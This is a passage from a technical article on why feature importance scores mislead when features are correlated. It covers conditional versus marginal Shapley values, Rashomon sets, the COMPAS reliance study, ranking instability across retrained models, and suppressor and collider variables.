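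The conditional rule avoids these rows, but its scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy of a feature can change the scores of all the others. Suppose the example with f = x1 has a third column, x3, that duplicates x2. The feature x1 now comes first in only a third of the orders, where it adds 2. In the rest it adds 0.2, so its score falls from 1.1 to 0.8. The columns x2 and x3 score 0.6 each and together outscore the only feature the model uses. With ten identical columns instead of two, x1 scores 0.36 and the ten columns share 1.64, although the model and its predictions have not changed. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same lending model if only one of them included a column that duplicates a protected characteristic.

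Under the marginal rule, a column that the model ignores always scores zero, and adding it doesn't change the other columns' scores. But if the developer retrains the model with the extra column, the model may start to use it. Basu and Maji (2020), in *Multicollinearity Correction and Combined Feature Effect in Shapley Values*, tested this on house prices with 331 predictors. They added a near-copy of one feature, retrained five types of model, and calculated Shapley values for the price of one randomly chosen house. In a random forest, the feature's score went from −210.9 to −107.8, and the copy scored −102.4. The score also split roughly in half in the other four models.

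Basu and Maji regard the halving as an error and propose a correction that restores both scores to about −210. But the corrected scores no longer add up to the prediction, and a reader who added them would count the same effect twice. If the forest uses both columns about equally, the original scores of −107.8 and −102.4 describe it well. They would mislead only someone who wanted to know how much the underlying quantity matters, regardless of which column records it.

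### The dispute over the right rule

Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only way of dividing a payoff that satisfies certain conditions. The scores must add up to the total. Players who contribute equally to every group must receive equal scores, and a player who never contributes must receive zero. When two games are combined, each player's score must be the sum of their scores in the separate games. These conditions apply to the payoffs v(S), not to the model, although people often cite the proof in favour of SHAP. In the table above, x2 changes the conditional payoff from 0 to 1.8, so its score of 0.9 satisfies the conditions. The proof does not show whether x2 should change the payoff.

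Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal rule on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the program. A person's height and weight may influence each other or have a common cause, but typing a new height into the program doesn't change the weight entered. The entered numbers cause the output, so to find out how one of them affects it, we should fix that number and let the others vary as they normally do. In the notation of causal inference, the average output under do(x1 = 2) is exactly the marginal payoff. We don't need to know how the characteristics affect each other in the world to make this argument, and its conclusions apply only to the program.

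They think Kernel SHAP was right by accident, because the quantity it used as an approximation was actually the correct one. They warn against "improving" it with better estimates of the conditional payoff. One of the papers they have in mind is *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* by Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), which takes the opposite position.

Aas and colleagues argue that v(S) should be the best available estimate of the prediction when only the features in S are known. Under squared error, that estimate is the conditional average. Someone who knows that x2 = 2 and still expects x1 to be 0 is ignoring useful information. The conditional distributions are hard to estimate because there is one for every group of features, and 28 features form about 268 million groups. Aas and colleagues approximate them, for example by assuming that the features are jointly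 normal or by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the case being explained.

Both teams ran experiments, and each found that its own rule was more accurate. In a simulation with ten skewed features, Aas and colleagues' best method had an average error of 0.20, compared with 1.18 for Kernel SHAP. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models to smartphone motion data and found that the marginal scores were closer to the true scores. But Aas and colleagues defined the true score as the conditional value, while Janzing and colleagues defined it as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the marginal value. The experiments therefore show how well each method estimates its own target, but not which target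 is right.

The choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model on 12,696 bank customers to predict mortgage default from 28 features, which summarised a year of account balances and transactions. They added up the scores within twelve groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP, so a bank explaining its decision to this customer could give contradictory reasons depending on the method it used.

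Chen and colleagues argue that the best rule depends on the purpose. They recommend the marginal rule for being "true to the model" and the conditional rule for being "true to the data". To illustrate the first purpose, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers on a lending site would default. They ranked each applicant's features by one rule or the other, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly how much the output changes when a feature is set to its average. The result confirms that the marginal rule tracks the model's formula, but it doesn't show whether an applicant could change one of these features without changing others.

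In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a type of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few of a group of correlated genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped while keeping a correlated one. The marginal rule achieved similar results when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours.

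The conditional rule can also score a feature that the developer deliberately left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero because it is correlated with the inputs. The researchers suggest that the same approach could reveal when a model depends indirectly on a protected characteristic, although they note that an auditor could look for such proxies just by checking correlations.

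Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because the marginal rule depends on how the model behaves on inputs it was never trained for, while the conditional rule requires a second model of how the features are related and a decision about which columns to include. They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as general measures of feature importance and should be used only in narrow settings where their meaning is clear. Causal knowledge about the features can sometimes settle the choice. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), the scores match the marginal scores if a common cause explains the correlation, and the conditional scores if the features influence each other.

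Chen and colleagues reply that having two rules is not a flaw, because the rules serve different purposes. They are convincing on this point, since a reader who is told the purpose knows how to interpret the 2 and 0 or the 1.1 and 0.9. But stating the purpose does not make the marginal rule's inputs realistic or determine how many copies of x2 belong in the table. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy".

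Reporting one score for a group of correlated features avoids part of the problem. In the example, x1 and x2 together score 2 under either rule. The rules agree on group totals whenever the groups are independent of each other and the model adds up their separate effects. Probably neither condition held exactly in the mortgage data, where the group totals under the two rules differed even in sign.

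### When an irrelevant feature scores higher

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, raise an objection that applies even when the features are independent and the two rules agree. They look for minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. Fixing the features in such a set at their current values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would lose this guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

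Their example is a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1, which predicts 0 when all four are 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this prediction. Any set of features that guarantees it must include these three, because changing any one of them to 1 changes the prediction to 1. Feature 1 is irrelevant here because the other three are enough to guarantee the prediction.

A simple rule that behaves this way predicts 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other features is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the 16 possible inputs are equally likely, the average prediction is 3/16, or 0.1875. The table shows how the average changes when we learn that feature 1 is 0, depending on how many of the other features we already know to be 0.

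| Other features already known | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the four changes, 0.172. The other three features score −0.120 each. Feature 1 therefore has the largest score in absolute terms, even though it is irrelevant.

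*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the defect in this tree can also occur in functions with any number of yes-or-no features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes functions in which a relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not, and it proposes a different measure that avoids this problem.

A defender of Shapley values can answer that the two approaches measure different kinds of importance. Feature 1 matters to the rule as a whole, because the output can be 1 only when feature 1 is 0. Its score is positive because a value of 0 makes an output of 1 more likely, even though the other features then outweigh that effect. Relevance does not reflect this influence, because it depends only on what is needed to guarantee one particular prediction.

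This answer justifies the arithmetic, but it does not help someone who has received an unfavourable decision and wants to know what it depended on. If an output of 0 means that a bank has refused a loan, changing feature 1 alone would not reverse the refusal, but changing any one of the three lower-ranked features would. The ranking is misleading for that purpose, and a more accurate estimate of the Shapley values would not improve it.

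### A test by Bank of England staff

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested how well popular methods cope with mild correlation. (The blog publishes its writers' views, not the Bank's.) They generated two data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one, while in the other most pairs were weakly correlated and a few strongly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, a pattern they consider typical of credit and economic data. The outcome in both was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

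On each data set they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model (which adds up many small decision trees) and a neural network. They then ranked the features using SHAP, permutation importance, LIME (which fits a simple model around a single case) and partial dependence plots (which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies). They compared each ranking with the order of the coefficients that had generated the data, using a measure that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

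With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs agreement was negative. In many runs, one of the three most influential features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no influence took the higher places. Cickovic and Serafino stress that an analyst normally has only one data set and so cannot tell whether its ranking is one of the bad ones.

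The test shows that these scores are an unreliable guide to the process that generated the data, even when that process is a simple sum and the correlations are modest. It is weaker evidence that the scores describe the models wrongly. A forest trained on correlated features may rely on a feature with a small coefficient, and the test would count a score that reflects this as an error. To separate the two kinds of failure, the experimenters would have to compare the scores with what each trained model does. Their agreement figures also cover only the top ten features, where small errors can change the order if the coefficients are close together.

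Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use with many features. They recommend sorting features into meaningful groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting scores for the groups, although they admit that defining the groups can be a research project in itself. They also suggest changing the inputs systematically and observing how the predictions change. The analyst must again choose whether to change correlated features separately or together. If the loan amount goes up and the monthly repayment stays the same, the model is assessing a loan that may not exist. If both go up, the test doesn't show which one the model responded to.

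## Equally accurate models that rely on different features

A feature importance score that describes its model perfectly can still mislead an analyst who wants to learn about the data, because another model may predict almost as well from different features.

Suppose that x1 and x2 each have mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is 0.99, and that the outcome Y always equals x1. The model f = x1 makes no errors. The model f = x2 shares no input with it, yet its average squared error is only 0.02, so it explains 98% of the variance in Y. Some combinations of the two features do equally well:

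| Model | Average squared error | Permutation importance of x1 | Permutation importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.98 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 0.02 | 7.96 | 1.98 |

On real cases the four models make nearly the same predictions, but their scores for x1 range from 0 to almost 8. LOCO is the same for all four, 0.02 for x1 and 0 for x2, because it depends on what happens when the analyst retrains.

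Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

### The range of reliance among good models

Fisher and colleagues propose to study all the good models together. The analyst chooses a class of models F, a reference model and a margin ε. The reference could be a rule already in use, such as a flowchart for judging injuries in an emergency room. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's:

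> R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(Y, f(X))] ≤ E[L(Y, f_ref(X))] + ε }

Model class reliance is the lowest and the highest reliance on a feature found in this set:

> MCR = [ min MR(f), max MR(f) ], taken over all f in R(ε)

Model reliance (MR) is the ratio form of permutation importance. If the upper limit of MR is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower limit is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature. These conclusions hold for any training algorithm that produces models in the class.

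In the example, f = x1 has zero loss, so the range has to be calculated from differences in loss instead of ratios. With f = x1 as the reference and a margin of 0.02, all four models in the table belong to the set, and the permutation importance of x1 ranges from about 0 to about 8 among linear models. A margin of 0.005 narrows the range to between about 0.5 and 4.5. Every model in this smaller set relies on x1, so whether x1 counts as indispensable depends on how much extra error the analyst tolerates.

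Fisher and colleagues hope that the range will also reveal something about the process that generated the data. Even if the class doesn't contain the true relationship, it may contain a good model that relies on the feature to the same degree. They tested this by fitting straight-line models to simulated data with a curved relationship. Intervals based on the range covered the true reliance at the intended rate until the curvature became strong. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from retraining one model on many resampled data sets, began to fail at weaker curvature. The range-based intervals were two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because both kinds of interval narrowed around a biased estimate.

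### The COMPAS study

Courts in the United States use risk scores when deciding on bail, sentencing and parole. One of these scores, COMPAS, comes from a company that keeps its formula secret. COMPAS is known not to use race as an input, but it could depend on race through other inputs associated with race. Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to bound how much COMPAS relies on race and sex.

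They took public records from Broward County, Florida, and kept the 3,373 defendants whom the records class as African-American or Caucasian. Their models predict a defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the defendant reoffended. The inputs were race and sex, which they call inadmissible, and three that they call admissible: age, number of prior offences, and whether the current charge is a felony.

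Their model class was a flexible kernel regression, which predicts a defendant's score from the defendant's similarity to each of 500 others and limits how sharply the predictions can vary. They used those 500 defendants to train a reference model and set the margin at 10% of that model's cross-validated squared error. They then used the remaining 2,873 defendants to calculate reliance, shuffling each group of inputs together.

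| Inputs | Reliance of the reference model | Range in the Rashomon set | 95% bootstrap interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex can raise the loss of a good model in this class by at most 56%, and some good models do not use these inputs at all. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest role in the COMPAS score, and a smaller role than the admissible inputs (age, record and charge). The ranges for the two groups of inputs do not overlap, so every model in the set relies more on the admissible inputs than on race and sex. However, the bootstrap intervals overlap slightly, so this comparison is less certain than the ranges suggest.

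To apply these limits to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues must assume that their class contains a good model that relies on race and sex exactly as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded proxies for them. This is weaker than assuming that COMPAS belongs to the class, but nobody outside the company can check it directly. Fisher and colleagues also caution that COMPAS's reliance on the admissible inputs could exceed 3.61. No model in the class, good or bad, can exceed that value, because the class limits how sharply predictions can vary.

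The results also depend on how the study divides the inputs. Arrest rates differ between racial groups, especially for misdemeanours and drug offences, so a person's record may partly stand in for race. Any reliance on race through the record would appear under the admissible inputs, in the second row of the table. The study also combines race with sex, so it does not give a range for race alone. Whether the score's errors fall more heavily on one group is a separate dispute.

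### An argument that no ranking can satisfy everyone

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) make the stronger claim that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking can have all three properties that users of importance scores expect. They describe themselves as independent researchers. Their paper is a preprint dated May 2026 and names no journal or conference that has reviewed it.

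They write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f, and j ≻ k when a ranking places j above k. Their definitions are:

- A ranking is faithful to a model f if j ≻ k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- A ranking is complete if, for every pair of features, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j.

They also assume that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j scores higher than k in some model f and lower than k in another model f′. They call this the Rashomon property.

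Suppose, for contradiction, that a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it places one of the two features above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it keeps this order for every model, including f′. But k has a higher importance score than j in f′, so a ranking faithful to f′ must place k above j, which is a contradiction.

The argument is valid, but it follows almost entirely from the definitions and doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to f requires j ≻ k, and faithfulness to f′ requires k ≻ j, so no single ranking can be faithful to both models. A tie would not help, because the definition requires a strict order wherever a model's scores differ. Caraker and colleagues' claim that a user can pick any two of the three properties is therefore wrong under their own definition. The claim is right if faithfulness means only that a ranking never reverses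 a model's order, because a tie then satisfies faithfulness and stability but not completeness.

### When good models disagree about the order

The assumption that matters most in practice is that two good models rank two features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues justify it by symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in any model produces an equally accurate model with the two importance scores swapped. This argument is sound for features that are truly interchangeable.

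They also claim that the property is inevitable at any correlation above zero if the training algorithm involves chance and has no built-in preference between features. That goes too far, because the features must also matter about equally for the outcome. Their own experiments include counterexamples. In loan data from Lending Club, a US lending platform, they found three correlated groups of features. In one group, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. No pair changed order when they retrained, because age contributed about three times as much as credit history. In a simulated credit data set, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 and also never changed order.

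Two independent features with equal coefficients would also swap ranks from one sample to the next, but their scores would be close in every model, so a reader could see that the order means little. Correlated features are more misleading because one can score far above the other in one model and equally far below it in the next, like the scores of 2 and 0 in the table.

Gradient boosting can produce such gaps by chance. It builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Once an early tree has split on x1, it has accounted for much of the information x1 and x2 share, so later trees gain less from splitting on x2. Caraker and colleagues derive from this that the leading feature's score should be 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, which is 5.3 times at a correlation of ρ = 0.9. When they counted the splits in trained models, the ratio was only between 1.3 and 2.5,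 depending on tree depth, so the formula is at best a rough guide. The trees in a random forest do not build on one another, and such differences average out as the forest grows. A lasso may keep one feature and drop the other.

The order of features can also depend on which parts of training are random. XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting, often trains each tree on a random part of the data. When Caraker and colleagues turned this off, all 50 of their random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) produced the same ranking. A team that uses such settings and always trains on the same data will never see a conflict, but may see one as soon as the data change. In an experiment on tumour measurements, 45 pairs of features had an unstable order when each model was trained on a different 80% of the rows, compared with 67 pairs when only XGBoost's own sampling varied.

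Caraker and colleagues checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and found two contradictions in an earlier version of their assumptions. The check confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe how real models train.

### A survey of 77 data sets

To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues collected 77 public data sets, mostly from a suite for comparing machine learning methods. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each data set, changing only the random seed, and each tree used 80% of the rows and 80% of the features. They scored every feature by its average absolute SHAP value over up to 500 cases. For each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5, they calculated the share of the 20 models that ranked the pair in the less common order. They classed a data set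 as unstable if this share exceeded 10% for at least one pair.

By this standard, 52 of the 77 data sets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 77%. The rate was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. In a further test on eight of the data sets, with varying numbers and depths of trees and learning rates, between four and six were unstable.

The 68% is the share of data sets with at least one unstable pair of features, even if both features are near the bottom of the ranking and nobody would act on either. The paper's introduction wrongly describes it as the share in which the most important feature changes after retraining. Data sets with more features also have many more pairs, which probably explains much of the difference between small and large data sets.

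Caraker and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. A pair whose order would flip in exactly 10% of all possible models has only a 32% chance of crossing the threshold. But the small number of models also produces false alarms. A pair that would flip in 5% of models has about an 8% chance of crossing it, and a data set with 20 such pairs would probably count as unstable if the pairs were independent. The survey is good evidence that seeds often change the order of some correlated features, but it doesn't establish how often they change a conclusion that matters.

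In the tumour data, which researchers often use to demonstrate SHAP, the features for the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Their average scores across 50 models were 0.940 and 0.901, and their order had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% that random ordering would give. A study that trained one model and reported that perimeter matters more than area would be right about that model, but another team could easily find the opposite.

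### Finding the models in the set

Changing the seed finds only some of the good models. To calculate the true range of a feature's importance, an analyst needs the whole Rashomon set, or at least its extremes. Fisher and colleagues developed procedures for doing this with linear and kernel models. They left neural networks as an open problem because even finding the lowest loss for these networks is unsolved.

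A computer can in principle list every good small decision tree. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define a tree's loss as its share of wrong predictions plus a small penalty for each leaf (an end point where the tree makes its prediction). They note that the set of good trees can exceed 10¹² with just ten features and a depth of four. An earlier program, TreeFARMS, returns the trees in no particular order, so an analyst who sets too wide a margin for what counts as good and runs out of time may not have the best ones.

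Their own program, SORTD, lists the trees from best to worst. At each split it keeps sorted lists of possible subtrees for the left and right branches, pairs the best of each, and then moves one step down either list to find the runner-up. If the two best left subtrees add 0.10 and 0.40 to the loss, and the two best right subtrees add 0.10 and 0.32, the best tree has a loss of 0.20, and the candidates for second place have losses of 0.42 and 0.50. Arslan and colleagues report running times up to a hundred times shorter than the previous best. The analyst can stop at any time with what amounts to the Rashomon set for a smaller margin. A reliance range calculated from it may then be too narrow for the margin the analyst had in mind. (The list also allows a choice among equally accurate trees by a second criterion, such as fairness.)

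Most methods of this kind handle a single type of model. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) vary both the type of model and its settings, such as the depth of a tree, and keep every combination whose loss comes close to the best. Training every candidate would take too long, so their algorithm uses a statistical model to predict the losses of untried combinations and trains those that will most reduce the uncertainty about which ones qualify. They found that importance scores can vary substantially between types of model, and question the common practice of interpreting data through only one.

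Their sets contain only models that a training algorithm returns for some choice of settings. Fisher and colleagues' definition is wider. It admits both models in the opening example, although an algorithm that minimises loss would hardly ever return 2·x1 − x2, because f = x1 is simpler and more accurate. The appropriate set depends on the question. To find out whether another team would reach the same ranking, an analyst needs the models that ordinary training produces. The wider definition is safer for a secret model such as COMPAS, whose developer may have had aims other than accuracy.

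### Ranges, averages and ties

Reporting a range avoids choosing one good model arbitrarily, but it may give the reader little useful information. In the example, the permutation importance of x1 lies between about 0 and 8, and that of x2 between about 0 and 2. Because both ranges start near 0, a reader might wrongly conclude that a good model could do without both features at once. Variable importance clouds, which Ewald and colleagues use, prevent this mistake by recording each model's scores for all features together.

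Fisher and colleagues also define a range for conditional model reliance, which is usually much narrower. In difference form, the range for x1 shrinks to between 0 and about 0.08. The models then seem to rely on x1 to a similar degree, but only because x1 adds so little information to what x2 already provides.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging. Their method, DASH, trains a number of models independently and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values across them. In simulated data with groups of correlated features, the flip rate fell from between 16% and 19% for single models to less than 4% for averages over 25. The number of models required depends on how close the features are. If Δ is the difference between two features' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model, then keeping the chance of a reversed order below 5% takes about

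> M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

models. For the perimeter and area of the nuclei, the formula gives about 120. For features that are exactly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough.

Importance scores averaged over several models describe what a training procedure tends to produce, but they may be wrong about the model in use. For the models f = x1 and f = x2, the average permutation importance of each feature is about 1, which is not its score in either model. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging gave every applicant a stable reason, but a lender rejects people with one model, and the averaged reason could name a feature that this model barely uses. Caraker and colleagues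 accept that someone debugging a deployed model should report its own scores, with a warning that they are unstable. A rejected applicant has at least as strong a claim to the scores of the model that the lender used.

An analyst can also leave features unranked when their scores are too close. One method that Caraker and colleagues tested puts a confidence interval around each score and ranks two features only if their intervals do not overlap. Its flip rate was between 0.2% and 3.1%, but it left almost half the correlated pairs unranked. Ties also do not always divide features into separate groups. If the analyst treats scores less than 0.15 apart as equal, then 1.0 ties with 0.9 and 0.9 ties with 0.8, but 1.0 ranks above 0.8.

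As with Shapley values, a single score for a group of features is often more useful than individual scores when the same few features swap ranks from model to model. If the analyst shuffles x1 and x2 together, so that each row receives both values from the same other row, the permutation importance of the pair is 2, 1.98, 1.99 and 2.02 for the four models in the opening table. These scores are nearly identical, although the scores for the individual features differ widely between models. Shuffling the features together also avoids creating unrealistic combinations of the two. The group score does not show which of the two features a model uses, which an auditor may still need to know.

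## Why a high score does not mark a cause or a useful intervention

A feature may be unrelated to the outcome, and changing it may have no effect, even if every accurate model relies on it and a score measures that reliance correctly.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose Y and S are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature x1 equals Y + S, and the feature x2 equals S. The model f = x1 − x2 predicts Y perfectly. Permutation importance is twice the squared coefficient times the variance, which gives 4 for x1 and 2 for x2. Yet x2 is independent of Y, so knowing x2 alone does not help predict Y.

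Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in their paper on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A marker in the body reveals a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs by sex. A model that knows a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that the model relies on sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

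Other scores also credit x2:

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value with accuracy as the payoff | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Local Shapley value, marginal rule | x1 | −x2 |
| Local Shapley value, conditional rule | 0.75·x1 − 0.5·x2 | 0.25·x1 − 0.5·x2 |

These scores are all correct. The model uses x2, and without x2 even the best retrained model has an average squared error of 0.5. Like the coin flips in the first section, x2 helps us predict Y once we know the other feature. The mistake is to infer that x2 is associated with Y on its own, and a larger score doesn't make that inference safer. If S had a variance of 100, the permutation scores would be 202 and 200, but x2 would still not be associated with Y on its own.

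### Which methods credit a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a range of popular methods on a similar problem. The outcome Y is −1 or 1 with equal chance, x1 is Y plus noise, and x2 is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of c. The most accurate classifier is linear, and its weight on x2 is −c·s1/s2 times its weight on x1, so it uses x2 whenever the noises are correlated.

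In that case, permutation importance, partial dependence plots, LIME and SHAP all give x2 a nonzero score, and SHAP does so under both the marginal and the conditional rule. Integrated gradients, which add up a model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a baseline input, also give x2 a nonzero score. Counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that would reverse a prediction, also involve changing x2. Looking only at the highest-ranked features does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of x1.

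In the example with f = x1 − x2, a few methods give x2 a score of exactly zero. The activation pattern is the covariance between a feature and the model's output, which is zero for x2 because the output equals Y. An M-plot shows the average prediction among real cases that share a value of the feature. For x2 this average is the same at every value, so FIRM, a score that measures how much the average varies, is also zero. One Shapley method, which divides up the share of variance explained, gives x2 zero if the analyst calculates every payoff from the full model, but a negative score if the analyst retrains the model for each group of features.

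The activation pattern, M-plots and FIRM assign no importance to the suppressor, x2, because they examine each feature without holding the others fixed. For the same reason, they miss features that matter only in combination, such as the two coin flips. Wilming and colleagues instead attribute these methods' success with x2 to their use of the data's correlation structure, but conditional SHAP also uses that structure and still assigns importance to x2.

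The dispute is partly about what importance means. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This excludes suppressors by definition, as well as the coin flips. The requirement is sensible for a list of risk factors, but an auditor checking whether a diagnostic model uses a patient's sex would need a score that credits suppressors.

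### Using causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that an analyst needs to know how the data arose to separate suppressors from other features. In their example, a doctor tests a patient for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction not to eat breakfast. The blood glucose reading is

> G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the grams of carbohydrate eaten, and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others. C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent.

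Suppose the reading is 125. By Bayes' rule, a patient who ate 20 grams has a 96% chance of having diabetes, while one who ate 100 grams has less than a 0.01% chance, because the large breakfast accounts for the high reading. So when glucose is known first, a large breakfast lowers the estimated risk. The breakfast's Shapley value is negative, and a reader might conclude that eating more protects against diabetes.

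Glucose is a collider, which means that two variables, here breakfast and diabetes, both influence it. They are unrelated in the whole population but become associated among people with the same reading. Martin and Haufe remove this association by changing how the other features enter the calculation. Where the usual formula observes the features in a group S, theirs sets them by intervention:

> importance of Xⱼ in the context of S = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

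If someone fixed the glucose reading at 125, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate would then provide no information about diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. Glucose keeps its score, including the credit for the extra precision gained from knowing what the patient ate. Averaging these differences with the usual Shapley weights gives the causal context Shapley (cc-Shapley) value.

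In the suppressor example, if x2 is the source of the noise in x1, the cc-Shapley value is 0 for x2 and 0.75·x1 − 0.5·x2 for x1. These scores no longer add up to the prediction. For example, when Y is 2 and S is 1, the prediction is 2 but the scores total 1.75. The scores also describe the best possible predictions of Y, not a particular model, so an auditor could not use them to tell that f = x1 − x2 depends on x2.

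Martin and Haufe tested the method on a second set of synthetic diabetes data. A high body mass index appeared to lower the risk of diabetes under conventional Shapley values, but to raise it under cc-Shapley values, as medical research has found. They also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. When one feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it greatly changed another feature's regression coefficient, but setting it by intervention did not.

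The method requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Algorithms can sometimes infer the graph from data, as one did for the linear systems, but constructing it often requires expert knowledge. The method also assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones. The analyst must fit two models for every combination of a feature and a group of other features, which is impractical for large tables.

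Other causal versions of Shapley values score the breakfast example differently. Martin and Haufe report that *Causal Shapley Values* still gives carbohydrate a negative score. do-Shapley, which also intervenes on the feature being scored, gives both features zero because changing a patient's breakfast or glucose reading would not change whether the patient has diabetes. Those zeros are correct for someone looking for a treatment, but they don't help a doctor choose a test. A cc-Shapley value is more useful to the doctor, but a high value does not identify a cause.

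### Confounders, mediators and effects of the outcome

Suppressors are an unusual case, since most features with high scores are associated with the outcome. But an association can arise in several ways:

| Causal structure | How the data arise | Permutation importance of x | Change in Y if someone raises x by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → Y (cause) | Y = 0.5·x + noise | 1 | 0.5 |
| x ← Z → Y (confounder) | x = Z + noise, Y = Z | 1 | 0 |
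| Y → x (effect of the outcome) | x = Y + noise | 1 | 0 |
| x → M → Y (mediator) | M = x + noise, Y = M | 0 | 1 |

In the first three rows, x has a variance of 2, Y has a variance of 1, Z is unrecorded, and the best model is 0.5·x. If all the variables are normally distributed, the three structures produce exactly the same data on x and Y, so no score can distinguish them.

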